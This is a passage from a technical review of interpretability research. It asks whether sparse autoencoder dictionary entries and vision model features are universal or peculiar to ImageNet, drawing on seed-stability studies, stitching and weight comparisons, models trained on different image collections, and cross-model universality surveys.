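Vision SAEs are certainly unstable too. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) fitted dictionaries to the ImageNet activations of several vision models, with four seeds each. Their stability score is the average cosine similarity under the best one-to-one pairing π of the m entries:

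Stability(D, D′) = max over π of (1/m) Σₖ cos(Dₖ, D′π(k))

A TopK SAE on DINOv2 scored 0.54, although it reconstructed the activations well (R² = 0.90). Fel and colleagues suggest that, as a first approximation, half the concepts return in a new run. This can't be inferred from the score alone, because the average would also be 0.54 if every entry had a mediocre match.

Their remedy, the archetypal SAE, uses a clustering algorithm to summarise the activations as 32,000 typical points. Each dictionary direction must be a weighted average of these points. A relaxed version, which allows a small correction to the average, raised stability on DINOv2 to 0.93 at almost the same R². But the typical points come from ImageNet photographs, so the method ties the dictionary more closely to ImageNet than an ordinary SAE does, and a stable entry can still be peculiar to ImageNet. The published pseudocode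 also gives the averaging weights the same starting values every time, so runs that use the same typical points would start from the same dictionary. This may account for some of the stability.

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, could not get the archetypal SAE to work reliably in their settings and left it out of their comparison. They fitted seven other methods to the ImageNet activations of CLIP and DINOv2, using three seeds, three dictionary sizes and three levels of sparsity. An ordinary SAE computes its code in a single step. Their own method, ConSDL, instead searches for a good sparse code for each activation separately, which takes more computation. Besides comparing directions, they measured whether matched entries rise and fall together over the same images. Four of the methods had these averages over all sizes and sparsity levels:

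| Method | CLIP, cosine similarity | CLIP, correlation of codes | DINOv2, cosine similarity | DINOv2, correlation of codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka SAE (nested dictionaries) | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| BatchTopK SAE (one sparsity limit per batch) | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| TopK SAE | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| ConSDL | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.78 |

The noise floor therefore depends heavily on the method. It also depends on the settings, since the cosine similarity was only 0.56 for the largest and least sparse TopK dictionaries on CLIP. Near-duplicate entries can also raise the score. A version of ConSDL without its penalty on near-identical entries scored 0.85 on CLIP, but thousands of its 12,288 entries were near-duplicates, and removing them lowered the score to 0.78.

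These figures help show whether joint training changes the USAE's dictionary or whether a new seed could explain the difference. In the USAE, 26% of the DINOv2 entries had a match above 0.5 in a separately trained SAE. If a share f of entries has a similarity above 0.5, the average over all entries can be at most f + 0.5(1 − f). The TopK average of 0.73 from Choi and colleagues therefore requires f to be at least 46%. By that standard, the USAE differs from a separate SAE by more than a new seed would explain, so joint training does change the dictionary. But the average of 0.54 from Fel and colleagues only requires f to be at least 8%, so the seed might explain the whole difference.

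### Other fitting data in language models

Most of the work on how the fitting data affect a dictionary concerns text. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount. They fitted SAEs to 5, 25 or 50 million activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B and compared each one with an SAE fitted to 500 million. The shares of entries that met Paulo and Belrose's standard were:

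| Activations used | BatchTopK SAE | ReLU SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

With 25 million activations, reconstruction was already close to that of the large SAE, although fewer than half of the entries matched. Two dictionaries can evidently reconstruct about equally well with largely different entries. Similarly, the dictionaries that Jacquier and colleagues fitted to ImageNet and Open Images had almost the same R² on Open Images, but that doesn't mean they contain the same concepts.

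The seed probably contributed little to this mismatch. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues show, the entry has the same number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same weights.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove when such dictionaries should agree. Suppose one SAE is fitted to a full set of activations and another to a random fraction of it. As the data grow, their entries converge under four conditions:

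- both runs minimise the same expected loss;
- the average loss on each sample approaches that expected loss;
- training finds the minimum;
- only one dictionary achieves the minimum, apart from reordering.

The differences between seeds suggest that real SAEs fail the third or fourth condition. Replacing ImageNet with another collection also violates the first. The expected loss is an average over images, so a different mix of images can change which dictionary minimizes it. Even with perfect training on unlimited data, the two collections might produce dictionaries with different entries, and neither dictionary would be wrong.

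How the data are chosen matters as well as how much is used. Ghosh and colleagues compared random samples with diverse samples, built by repeatedly adding the activation farthest from those already chosen. The activations in the diverse samples were 19 to 29% larger on average. Random samples gave better reconstruction, but diverse samples gave dictionary entries with more accurate automatic descriptions in 79% of the comparisons. ImageNet is more like a diverse sample than a random one because its makers set out to fill a long list of categories. This might make its dictionaries look more interpretable than those fitted to ordinary web photographs.

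Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, suspected that SAEs become unstable when the fitting text is unfamiliar to the model, so they had language models write their own text from an empty prompt. They fitted two SAEs with different seeds to each model's own text, did the same with each of three collections of instructions, and measured how many entries the two SAEs shared. For Pythia 2.8B, the share was 29% with the model's own text, 22% with each of two instruction collections, and 13% with the third, FLAN. For Pythia 1.4B, it was 71% with the model's own text and with the first two collections, and 61% with FLAN.

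In each of five other models, SAEs fitted to The Pile, a large and varied text collection, agreed more than SAEs fitted to text the model had generated itself, though in Gemma 2B the gap was less than 0.1 points. SAEs fitted to FineWeb, a collection of web pages, also agreed more than those fitted to self-generated text in four of the five models. Most of these gaps were under four points and rest on a single pair of seeds, so the ranking is uncertain. Cho and colleagues suggest that web text is varied enough to cover what the models have learned.

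This experiment compares SAEs fitted to the same collection with different seeds, so it doesn't test whether an SAE fitted to The Pile has the same entries as one fitted to FineWeb. The results indicate that variation between seeds can change with the data. A comparison of two collections therefore needs a seed baseline for each.

The general lesson should carry over to vision, since vision SAEs minimise the same kind of loss and are also unstable, but the percentages probably won't. The Pile and FineWeb are both broad collections, while ImageNet follows a fixed list of classes, so replacing ImageNet could have a larger effect than replacing one web corpus with another.

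### Other fitting images, and how to match the entries

There is less evidence from vision models on the effect of changing the images. Fel and colleagues report that altering 5% or 10% of the dataset gave a "similar trend" to changing the seed. Changes that small leave most of the dictionary's training images in place, and the score for changing the seed is already only 0.54, so any additional effect would be hard to see. The tench experiment by Zhang and colleagues instead removed one class entirely, and the single entry for that class disappeared. The USAE refitted on Open Images for *SPARC* can't isolate the effect of the images, because its backbones changed too.

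A proper test would fit dictionaries to ImageNet and to another collection and then match the entries. Paulo and Belrose's method provides the core of it, but a comparison between collections needs some additional precautions:

1. Fit several dictionaries to each collection with different seeds. Keep the backbone, dictionary size, sparsity and number of activations the same.
2. Express all directions in the backbone's original units. If each collection supplied its own mean and spread for standardising the activations, the same direction in the backbone could have different coordinates in the two dictionaries.
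3. Remove entries that never fire and near-duplicates.
4. Pair the entries of every two runs one-to-one, and record the share S whose cosine similarity exceeds a fixed threshold.
5. Subtract the agreement between collections from the agreement within them.

If A and B are the two collections, the last step gives

effect of the images = (S_AA + S_BB) / 2 − S_AB

As an invented example, suppose that two ImageNet runs that differ only in seed share 45% of their entries and two such Open Images runs share 41%, an average of 43%. If an ImageNet run and an Open Images run share 40%, changing the photographs lowered the overlap by only three points. If they share 15%, the drop is 28 points, and much of the dictionary depends on the image collection. Without the 43% baseline, a reader might take the 40% to mean that ImageNet had produced more than half of the concepts.

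A shared dictionary needs one more constraint: an entry's directions in the different backbones must all keep the same partner. The pairing π should therefore maximise the total similarity over the backbones i:

Σᵢ Σₖ cos(Dᵢ,ₖ, D′ᵢ,π(k))

If entries were paired separately for each backbone, entry 12 might match entry 40 in SigLIP and entry 97 in the ViT. Both matches could look excellent even though the two backbones no longer shared a single entry for that concept.

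One-to-one pairing can also exaggerate differences between dictionaries, because one may split a concept that another covers with a single entry. In a small ConSDL dictionary, Choi and colleagues found a single entry for golden retrievers. In a dictionary four times as large, it corresponded to six entries, for features such as fur, tails, muzzle shapes and puppies. A dictionary fitted to ImageNet, with its many dog breeds, might have all six where one fitted to street scenes has only a general dog entry. One-to-one pairing would then leave five of the six unmatched. Counting every close neighbour as well as the best partner would reveal the split. The matching method makes little difference in ordinary seed comparisons. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiment, one-to-one and nearest-neighbour matching selected almost the same entries.

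Dictionary entries with similar directions should also respond to the same things. Choi and colleagues checked this by recording how strongly each entry responds to each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, then pairing entries with similar responses. This ranked the methods in the same order as pairing by direction did. When comparing dictionaries fitted to two different image collections, this check would be fairest on images from a third.

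The same runs could test each entry separately. Suppose ten dictionaries were trained on ImageNet and ten on another collection. A snout entry that appeared in all twenty would depend little on which of the two collections the dictionary was trained on. If it appeared in all ten ImageNet dictionaries and none of the others, it would be a strong candidate for a dataset-induced concept, provided the other collection contained enough snouts.

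### Other backbones, same images

In *ViSAEBench*, Gohil, Sheng and Feng ran the same ImageNet-1k images through five vision transformers of the same size, which represent four kinds of pretraining. They fitted 60 SAEs to the activations and scored the SAEs on seven measures of quality. The choice of transformer explained over 90% of the variance on three measures and over 60% on five. Reconstruction error was the only measure for which the SAE's own settings mattered most.

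The clearest contrast was between the Masked Autoencoder, a model that learns by filling in hidden parts of images, and the other four backbones. The Masked Autoencoder's SAE entries had no spatial structure beyond chance in any configuration, while the other backbones' entries had strong spatial structure.

Fitting dictionaries to ImageNet therefore doesn't make them all alike, which counts against the crudest form of the sceptic's argument. But the measures describe only a dictionary's general character, so two dictionaries with very different scores could both contain an entry for snouts. The experiment also doesn't show that the backbone matters more than the images, because the images were the same throughout. Part of the backbone's influence may even come from the images it was trained on. Any such percentage depends on the range of settings tested, and a wider range of dictionary sizes,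 for example, might have given the SAE settings a larger share.

### Networks that have learned nothing

The most extreme change of backbone is to use an untrained one. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) fitted TopK SAEs to Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to several randomised versions of them. One version replaced all the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. Another did the same but kept the trained word embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input. A third used Pythia's weights from before its first training step. As a control, they gave the trained model a fresh random vector for every occurrence of a token, which destroys any consistent structure in the input.

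Heap and colleagues scored interpretability by having a language model describe each of 100 sampled entries per SAE, then testing whether a model given that description could pick out the tokens on which the entry fires. For the largest Pythia, the trained and randomised versions had similar scores, while the control was close to chance. Reconstruction measures were often similar too. The gap between trained and randomised versions was wider in small models, and Heap and colleagues note that earlier studies of one-layer transformers and of chess-playing transformers had found a clear advantage for trained networks.

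Entries from randomised models tended to fire on one token or a few, whereas entries from trained models fired on a wider variety of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if the network builds more abstract features. One possible reason for the high scores is that text already consists of many sparse components, which a random network largely preserves. An SAE could then recover components that a person can name, even though the network has learned nothing.

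An interpretable entry is therefore not necessarily a learned concept. In a random network, such an entry can only reflect the images or text, the architecture and the SAE. This makes it more plausible that vision entries such as yellow and blue owe little to training. A snout entry is more likely to be learned, because a random network is unlikely to group the snouts of different animals. The text experiment doesn't show which image entries depend on training, since images have no equivalent of a repeated token.

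Cho and colleagues later attributed the problem to unfamiliar fitting data, but their experiments with self-generated text used trained models, so those experiments don't address the result on random networks. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) looked for stricter measures in vision. They compared trained and untrained SAEs, using trained CLIP and DINOv2 networks for both. Most existing measures did not reliably distinguish the two kinds of SAE, but two new ones did. The first measures how well small groups of entries match attributes that people have labelled. The second uses pairs of synthetic images that differ in only one attribute, such as whether a bird's belly is solid or striped, and checks whether the entries matched to that attribute switch on or off with it.

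Paired images could also test a shared dictionary fitted to untrained backbones. Changing a yellow belly to a blue one might switch the right entries even in that dictionary. If replacing a dog's snout with a bird's beak switched the snout entry in the trained SigLIP, DINOv2 and ViT but no comparable entry in their untrained versions, training must have contributed the concept. Finding out whether it needed ImageNet's photographs to do so would mean examining the images used to train the backbones.

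## Experiments that change the images models learn from

Every test so far used backbones that were already trained. To test the effect of the images the backbones learned from, someone has to train networks from scratch on chosen sets of images and compare them. Ideally only the images would differ, and the networks would share the same architecture, objective, labels, number of images and length of training. Training from scratch takes a lot of compute, so most of this work uses small networks, and few experiments hold everything else fixed.

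### Sharing some of the images

Li and colleagues trained pairs of ResNet-18 image classifiers, variational autoencoders (networks that compress an input and rebuild it) and small language models. They varied the fraction of training data that the two models in each pair shared, from 0 to 1. For the image models, they repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. They used CKA to measure the models' similarity, both on data like the training data and on unfamiliar data. The unfamiliar data matter because two models could be similar on the images they were both trained on and on little else.

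In its linear form, CKA compares two tables of activations, X and Y, with one row per test image and each column centred on its mean:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The numerator is large when features in one model rise and fall with features in the other. Features that vary a lot affect the score far more than features that vary a little. Suppose each model has eleven uncorrelated features. One has a variance of 10 and is the same in both models, and the other ten have a variance of 1 and no counterpart in the other model. CKA is then 100 / (100 + 10), or 0.91, although ten of the eleven features belong to one model only. Two models can therefore have a high score even if many of their concepts depend on the training images.

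In the 2026 conference version, *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Vu, Li and colleagues report that similarity tended to rise with overlap in many of their settings. The evidence was clear for image and text classifiers, but the trends were weaker for models that generate language. They also found that more similar vision models are more easily fooled by the same adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause mistakes.

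To vary the task while keeping the images fixed, Li and colleagues built ColorShapeDigit800K, a synthetic dataset whose images combine a colour, a shape and a digit. Real datasets rarely allow such a test because they usually differ in both images and labels, as ImageNet and a collection of scenes do. Networks trained on more similar tasks had more similar representations, so identical images don't guarantee identical features.

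### Why the mutual information figures are not effect sizes

Li and colleagues compared the two influences by their mutual information with similarity. It was 0.36 for data overlap, 0.57 for task overlap and 0.75 for both together. It is tempting to conclude that the task matters about one and a half times as much as the data, but mutual information doesn't measure that. For overlap O and similarity S, it is

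I(O; S) = Σ p(o, s) log [p(o, s) / (p(o) p(s))]

This measures how much knowing the overlap reduces uncertainty about the similarity score. It does not measure how far the score moves. Two invented experiments, each with half its pairs at overlap 0 and half at overlap 1, make the difference clear:

| | CKA at overlap 0 | CKA at overlap 1 | Average rise in CKA | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
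| Tiny but perfectly reliable effect | Always 0.900 | Always 0.901 | 0.001 | 0.69 |
| Large but noisy effect | 0.3 in 90% of pairs, 0.9 in the rest | 0.9 in 90% of pairs, 0.3 in the rest | 0.48 | 0.37 |

The negligible effect has almost twice the mutual information of the large one. Mutual information also depends on which levels of overlap the experimenters chose and how they estimated the probabilities. The change in CKA from no overlap to full overlap, reported with the spread across seeds, would be more useful for the question about ImageNet.

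The higher figure for both factors together is also weaker evidence than it looks. Knowing both factors can't leave more uncertainty than knowing one, so the exact joint value must be at least as high as either single value. If an experiment varied the two overlaps independently, the exact joint value would have to be at least the sum of the single values, 0.93. The reported joint value is 0.75, so the three figures can't all be exact values from such an experiment, and small differences between them deserve little weight.

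### Shared images and a shared distribution

Models in Li and colleagues' zero-overlap condition can still have related training data. If the two training sets are halves of one dataset, the models share no photographs but learn from the same distribution, meaning the same mixture of subjects, styles and accidental patterns.

*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) shows that two halves of CIFAR-10 are practically the same dataset at the level of small patches. It took 5×5-pixel patches from the first 30,000 images and from the other 30,000, and computed the main directions in which the patches in each half vary. The inner product, which would be 1 for identical directions, was 0.9999996 for the leading pair and above 0.975 for every other pair.

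The same applies to larger patterns. ImageNet-1k has about 1,280 training photographs of cartons, many with the Chinese watermark. A random split of ImageNet would put about 640 of these photographs in each half, including many with the watermark. Two networks trained on the halves would probably both learn the watermark, despite sharing no photographs. Their agreement would be a product of ImageNet, but in an experiment on overlap it would appear as similarity at zero overlap.

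| Training images of the two networks | What a difference between the networks reflects | Carton watermark available to both? |
|---|---|---|
| The same photographs | Random variation between runs | Yes |
| Two random halves of ImageNet | The above, plus different individual photographs | Yes |
| ImageNet and a separately collected set of the same kinds of object | The above, plus different selection | Only if the second collection has it too |
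| ImageNet and satellite images | The above, plus different subject matter | Almost certainly not |

A sceptic about ImageNet is mainly concerned with how the images were selected, so the third row is the relevant comparison. Varying the overlap within a dataset compares only the first two rows. SigLIP and the ViT also have near-zero overlap, but their photographs may have been selected in related ways.

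### Objects, scenes and faces

Researchers began comparing networks trained on different image collections more than a decade ago. *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014) joined the first layers of one network to the last layers of another through a stitching layer, a learned map that converts the first network's activations into a form the second network's layers can use. If the hybrid still classifies well, the first network's features contain the information those layers use to classify images.

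The receiving network was AlexNet, an early image classifier trained on ImageNet-1k, and the tests used ImageNet's validation photographs. One donor network was also trained on ImageNet, another on scenes from the Places dataset, and a third on a mixture of the two. The first two convolutional layers were interchangeable regardless of the donor's training data. Up to the fourth layer, the ImageNet donor remained very compatible and the mixed donor slightly less so, while the Places donor was substantially less compatible in its deeper layers. At the fifth and last convolutional layer, no donor was a full substitute, and the Places donor fit worst.

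Features therefore recurred across networks in early layers but differed in deep ones. The mixed donor's results suggest that adding ImageNet to the training data restored much of the compatibility. But the Places network differed from AlexNet in its labels as well as its photographs, and the test covered only ImageNet classes. Training a network to recognise kitchens and beaches does little to make it distinguish dog breeds, even if its photographs contain many dogs.

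Stitching in the opposite direction gave a more favourable result. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) fed the features of an ImageNet network into a network trained on CelebA's faces. Even at the highest layers, the relative drop in accuracy was only 3%, and agreement was again best in the lower layers. This shows only that ImageNet features contain enough information for CelebA's task. The hybrid would work just as well even if the face network lacked most of what the ImageNet network represents, whereas a concept must be present in both models to count as an entry in a shared dictionary.

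In *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, Guth and Ménard (2024) compared what networks had learned by examining their weights. They trained VGG networks, a simple convolutional design, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and subsets of these. In most comparisons between datasets, they shrank the images to 32×32 pixels so that differences in resolution would not affect the results.

A convolutional layer mixes information across neighbouring positions and across channels, the separate feature maps that the previous layer produces. From the second layer on, a few basic filter patterns accounted for most of the spatial mixing. The same patterns appeared at every depth, on every dataset and even when the networks learned random labels, so they don't depend on ImageNet's class list.

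The channel part required more work, because each network numbers its channels arbitrarily. For activations φ(x) and φ′(x) of the same image x, Guth and Ménard found the rotation A that minimises the average of

‖Aφ(x) − φ′(x)‖²

They then rotated the next layer's weights in the same way and compared the directions in which those weights varied most. Their similarity score is 0 for a randomly rotated copy and 1 for the similarity expected from a fresh sample of neurons with the same statistics. As a practical maximum, they used the score between two networks trained on the same images from different starting points.

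For every pair of datasets, the leading directions were very similar over a range of layers, and the similarity gradually disappeared in deeper layers. This held for two sets of 100 ImageNet classes with no class in common, and for subsets of ImageNet compared with CIFAR. Guth and Ménard conclude that the earlier layers approach a universal encoding of natural images, while the deeper ones have to specialise for the final classifier.

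Their experiment with labels qualifies this. They trained networks on the same shrunken ImageNet images with either the true labels or random ones. Two networks with different random labels were highly similar up to the fifth layer, but a network with true labels and one with random labels had a similarity of only about 0.2. Randomising the labels therefore changed the encoding much more than swapping one photo collection for another, at least in the earlier layers. Random labels are an extreme case, since a network can only memorise them, but the result shows why an experiment that changes the training images should keep the objective fixed.

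CIFAR and ImageNet are also both collections of web photographs of nameable objects, so this comparison does not test universality across everything that can be seen. The agreement is weakest in the final layer, which is where Thasarathan and colleagues took each backbone's activations for the USAE. Shared early filters can support the universality of a dictionary entry for yellow or curves, but they provide little evidence that an entry for bottle caps is universal.

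More recent work on weights has looked for directions shared across whole collections of models. *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (2025) offers a theoretical account, but only for an idealised case that matches models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights. Such models may share directions only because they started from the same weights. Several of the collections consist of models trained from scratch, which this case does not cover, and the paper describes its analysis as "conditional motivation, not as a proof of universality".

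### Cells and satellite images

The best-controlled experiment on training images uses DINOv3, a modern backbone that learns without labels. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained three 300-million-parameter DINOv3 models from scratch, one on photographs that people had taken, one on satellite images and one on microscope images of cells. Each model had 10 million images and the same training schedule. Because none of them needed labels, the objective stayed the same too.

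Raugel and colleagues compared each model with recordings of human brain activity. They fitted a linear map from a model's activations to the brain's responses to the same photographs, then measured the correlation between predicted and actual responses on held-out photographs. Training improved this correlation for all three models. The model trained on ordinary photographs scored highest, and its advantage extended from V1, the first visual area of the cortex, to a region in the prefrontal cortex.

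They infer that all three models learned some visual features universal across these kinds of image, and that statistics common to different environments are enough to start early visual representations. This is plausible and fits the recurrence of early features in the stitching and weight comparisons. But the advantage of ordinary photographs in V1 suggests that even early features depend partly on the training images.

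The comparison with brains is also indirect. Two models can each correlate at 0.45 with the same brain response, about the highest value Raugel and colleagues report for any point in the brain, and still not correlate with each other, because they may predict different parts of the response. Comparing the three models directly, layer by layer, would show where their features diverge. The test images would need to include cell and satellite images, because ordinary photographs are outside the domain that the cell and satellite models learned.

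The contrast is also not a clean test of ImageNet. Raugel and colleagues drew the ordinary photographs from a pool of public Instagram posts, street views and ImageNet. The other two models' training data included neither ImageNet nor any other images of animals, furniture or bottles at normal scale.

### What a child sees

Video from cameras worn by infants is more useful here, because it shows many of the same household objects as ImageNet, but nobody chose, framed and posted the pictures. *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning* (Ke, Tsutsui and colleagues, 2025) examines CVCL, a network that other researchers had trained on about 200 hours of recordings from one child aged 6 to 25 months. CVCL learned by matching 600,285 video frames to 37,500 transcribed utterances addressed to the child.

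Ke and colleagues compared CVCL, the infant model, with an ImageNet-trained ResNeXt and with CLIP. CVCL's features resembled those of the other two models in early layers but differed significantly in the final layer. Ke and colleagues attribute this difference to CVCL's lack of varied high-level concepts.

Ke and colleagues also used an automatic method to label each neuron with the word, from a list of 30,427, that best matched the images activating it. They then counted how many of 200 object classes were the label of at least one neuron. CLIP and the ResNeXt covered more than half of the classes, and CVCL slightly less than half. Some of CVCL's neurons had labels such as "rug", which never occurred in the speech it learned from. To check these neurons against their labels, they used them to pick out the named object from four pictures, and this worked better than CVCL's own way of matching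 words to images.

However, a copy of the network with random weights covered about 28% of the classes, so a large part of any such count comes from the labelling method. The method also uses CLIP to identify what the images show, which may favour concepts that CLIP has learned. Still, CVCL's coverage was much closer to that of the broadly trained models than to that of the random copy, although its training images showed little beyond one child's surroundings. This is evidence against the idea that learning object concepts requires images selected the way ImageNet's were. The concepts CVCL lacks are harder to interpret, because its data were far less varied than the ResNeXt's and its training objective was different. Neurons with the same label in the two models may also respond to different images.

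A better-matched set of models now exists for video. V-JEPA learns by predicting the features of hidden parts of a clip, without labels or captions. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) trained a V-JEPA model on BabyView, about 868 hours of video from cameras worn by young children. It tested this model alongside one trained on 472 hours of recordings of three children and others trained on millions of general videos. The paper tests how the models respond to events that violate expectations, not whether they share features. But because the models have the same training objective, they would allow a fairer comparison of early and late layers than CVCL does.

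### A comparison of individual dimensions

The closest existing experiment to a test of concepts is in an appendix to *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026). It uses four AlexNets with the same architecture and objective, each trained on a different collection. The method breaks each network's responses to 22,248 object photographs into 50 non-negative dimensions, which play roughly the role of dictionary entries. It then scores how consistently each dimension recurs across 162 existing vision models. The averages were:

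| Training images | Average universality of the network's dimensions |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 0.106 |
| Open Images | 0.102 |
| Places (scenes) | 0.086 |
| VGGFace2 (faces) | 0.056 |

Many of the 162 reference models were trained on ImageNet. If their common dimensions were mostly products of ImageNet, the AlexNet trained on ImageNet should have had a clear advantage over the one trained on Open Images. The difference was only 0.004, compared with 0.050 between training on ImageNet and training on faces. This is some of the best evidence against that explanation, because it concerns individual dimensions and the networks had different training images but the same objective.

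The experiment is still small, with one network for each collection. The collections differ in size as well as content, and VGGFace2 has more than twice as many images as ImageNet-1k. All four networks scored far below the reference models' average of 0.196, which leaves less room for their scores to differ. The photographs used for the comparison show objects, which puts a network trained only on faces at a disadvantage. An average over 50 broad dimensions could also hide a few that only ImageNet produces, and entries as specific as bolts or bottle caps would probably not get a dimension of their own. The scores compare each AlexNet with the reference models, so they don't show whether the ImageNet and Open Images networks share the same dimensions with those models.

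### What a shared dictionary would add

No published study appears to have fitted a shared sparse dictionary to models that differ only in their training images. Most of the experiments above give one score for a whole layer. A moderate score could mean that every concept changed a little, or that most concepts are identical and a few hundred are missing. We could distinguish these cases with a shared dictionary, because each entry's firing pattern can be compared across models.

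An experiment could train two networks on ImageNet and two on Open Images, all with the same objective, and fit one dictionary to all four. The pairs trained on the same collection would give a baseline for how often each entry co-fires. In an invented example, a snout entry co-fires 55% of the time within a collection and 52% between collections, so it hardly depends on which of the two collections the networks learned from. If a bottle-cap entry co-fires 50% of the time within ImageNet but 5% in every other pair, it would be a strong candidate for a dataset-induced concept, provided Open Images contained enough bottle caps for a network to learn from. Removing the bottle-cap entry might barely change the networks' CKA scores.

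The images used to train the dictionary would have to come from both ImageNet and Open Images. Otherwise, the ImageNet networks would seem to have learned everything the Open Images networks had.

Synthetic images could make the test even stricter. In a generated dataset, the experimenter controls which things occur together and can put an artificial watermark on one class in one network's training set but not in the other's. A good method should then find a watermark entry that fires in only one of the two networks. If the entry fired in both, either the dictionary's loss created a false match or the second network learned to respond to such marks from something else in its images. Experimenters could also train networks on pure noise. Any entries these networks shared with an ImageNet model could not depend on photographs of objects.

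The existing DINOv3 models trained on images of cells and on satellite images could show which dictionary entries appear without everyday photographs. These entries would probably be edges, textures and simple shapes. The AlexNets trained on ImageNet and Open Images are the better pair for testing concepts such as snouts and bottle caps, because both datasets show everyday objects. However, both draw on Flickr, so they are not fully independent.

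## Comparisons across large collections of existing models

Training networks from scratch allows controlled comparisons, but only a few of them. Looking for recurring features in models that others have already trained takes less compute. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), an early example, searched a handful of image classifiers and image generators for single neurons that respond to the same parts of the same pictures. Later surveys cover far more models and mostly compare broader features. Their weakness is that published models differ in architecture, objective and training images at the same time, and many were trained on ImageNet.

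### Splitting 162 models into comparable dimensions

The most detailed survey is *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, by Mahner and colleagues, which also supplied the comparison of four AlexNets. It covers 99 convolutional networks, 51 transformers and 12 models of other designs. The test photographs come from THINGS, a collection of object pictures that is not part of the common training sets. Mahner and colleagues took 12 photographs of each of 1,854 kinds of object, 22,248 in all, and proceeded as follows:

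1. They ran every photograph through every model and recorded the activations z in the layer before the output.
2. For each model, they computed the similarity of every pair of photographs i and j as Sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² / 2σ²). This is 1 for identical activations and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The constant σ sets how fast it falls.
3. They approximated each similarity matrix as S ≈ WWᵀ, where W has one row per photograph, 50 columns and no negative numbers. Each column is a dimension, and its numbers, called loadings, show how strongly each photograph belongs to it.
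4. For every two models, they paired the 50 dimensions one-to-one with the Hungarian algorithm and scored each pair by its squared cosine similarity, s.
5. They shuffled the photographs in one of the two models 1,000 times, recomputed the scores and corrected s for chance agreement, in the same way as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*.
6. A dimension's universality is its average corrected score over the other 161 models.

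Two photographs count as similar in step 3 if they have high loadings on the same dimensions. A model that puts all pictures of food close together will therefore tend to get a food dimension. Each column lists the same photographs in the same order, so dimensions from two models can be compared directly, even if one model has 512 features and the other 2,048. The correction in step 5 is needed because even unrelated lists of non-negative numbers always overlap somewhat.

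Unlike the USAE, this method decomposes each model separately and looks for matches only afterwards, so joint training cannot create them. But it is coarser, because it describes all 1,854 kinds of object with fifty dimensions, whereas the USAE has 6,144 entries.

### What the models share

The dimensions' universality scores ranged from 0.0003 to 0.54, with an average of 0.196. To estimate the highest score possible, Mahner and colleagues factorised each model five times from different random starting points and compared the results. The median agreement was 0.84, so the most universal dimension reached 64% of this ceiling and the average dimension less than a quarter. The ceiling would be lower if it included the variation from retraining the models.

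For example, one dimension with a score of 0.30 groups close-ups of prepared food, and one with 0.29 groups green plants. A dimension of round, dial-like objects scored 0.15, and another, with no identifiable theme, scored 0.01. Most models (80%) have at least one dimension in the top quarter of all scores and at least one in the bottom quarter.

Paid raters looked at the 64 photographs with the highest loadings on each of 1,059 representative dimensions. They judged 78% of the least universal dimensions uninterpretable, but only 4% of the most universal ones. Of the most universal dimensions, 80% grouped photographs at least partly by the kind of thing pictured.

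The scores don't depend much on the details of the method. The ranking of the models by average universality correlated with the original ranking at 0.81 when the photographs came from ObjectNet, which shows objects in cluttered rooms and from unusual angles. Random subsets of 32 models gave a typical correlation of 0.97. The correlation was 0.83 when Mahner and colleagues scored each model only against models from other architectural families.

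They also repeated the analysis at earlier layers. Average universality was 0.377 near the input, 0.349 halfway through and 0.243 in late layers, compared with 0.196 just before the output. These averages are not strictly comparable, since each layer's dimensions were scored against other models' dimensions at the same depth. But they are consistent with the experiments on stitching and network weights, in which early features recurred more than late ones.

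### Does this answer the concern about ImageNet?

Mahner and colleagues conclude that neither the size nor the choice of training dataset changed universality substantially. They made three comparisons of training images:

| Comparison | Result | Does it set ImageNet against something else? |
|---|---|---|
| Six models trained on ImageNet-1k and six on ImageNet-21k | No detectable difference | No, both groups learned from ImageNet |
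| Seven CLIP models trained on different web collections | Scores closer together than those of seven random models | No, all seven learned from captioned web images |
| Four AlexNets trained on different collections | Faces lowest, ImageNet and Open Images nearly equal | Yes, but with one network per collection |

The first comparison does little to test whether the concepts are products of ImageNet, because ImageNet-1k is a subset of the larger database. Both groups of models were trained on photographs that the same people had collected in the same way, so a concept peculiar to ImageNet could be equally common in both.

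The comparison is also too small to show that the groups are equal. The standardised difference was −0.18 standard deviations. With six models a side, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from −1.3 to 1.0, so the data are compatible with a gap of a whole standard deviation in either direction. To establish equivalence, researchers would have to decide in advance which differences are too small to matter, then show that the interval contains only those. In the same paper, contrastive self-supervised networks were more universal than non-contrastive ones by 1.76 standard deviations, but with ten networks and a correction for multiple tests, even this very large gap was not significant.

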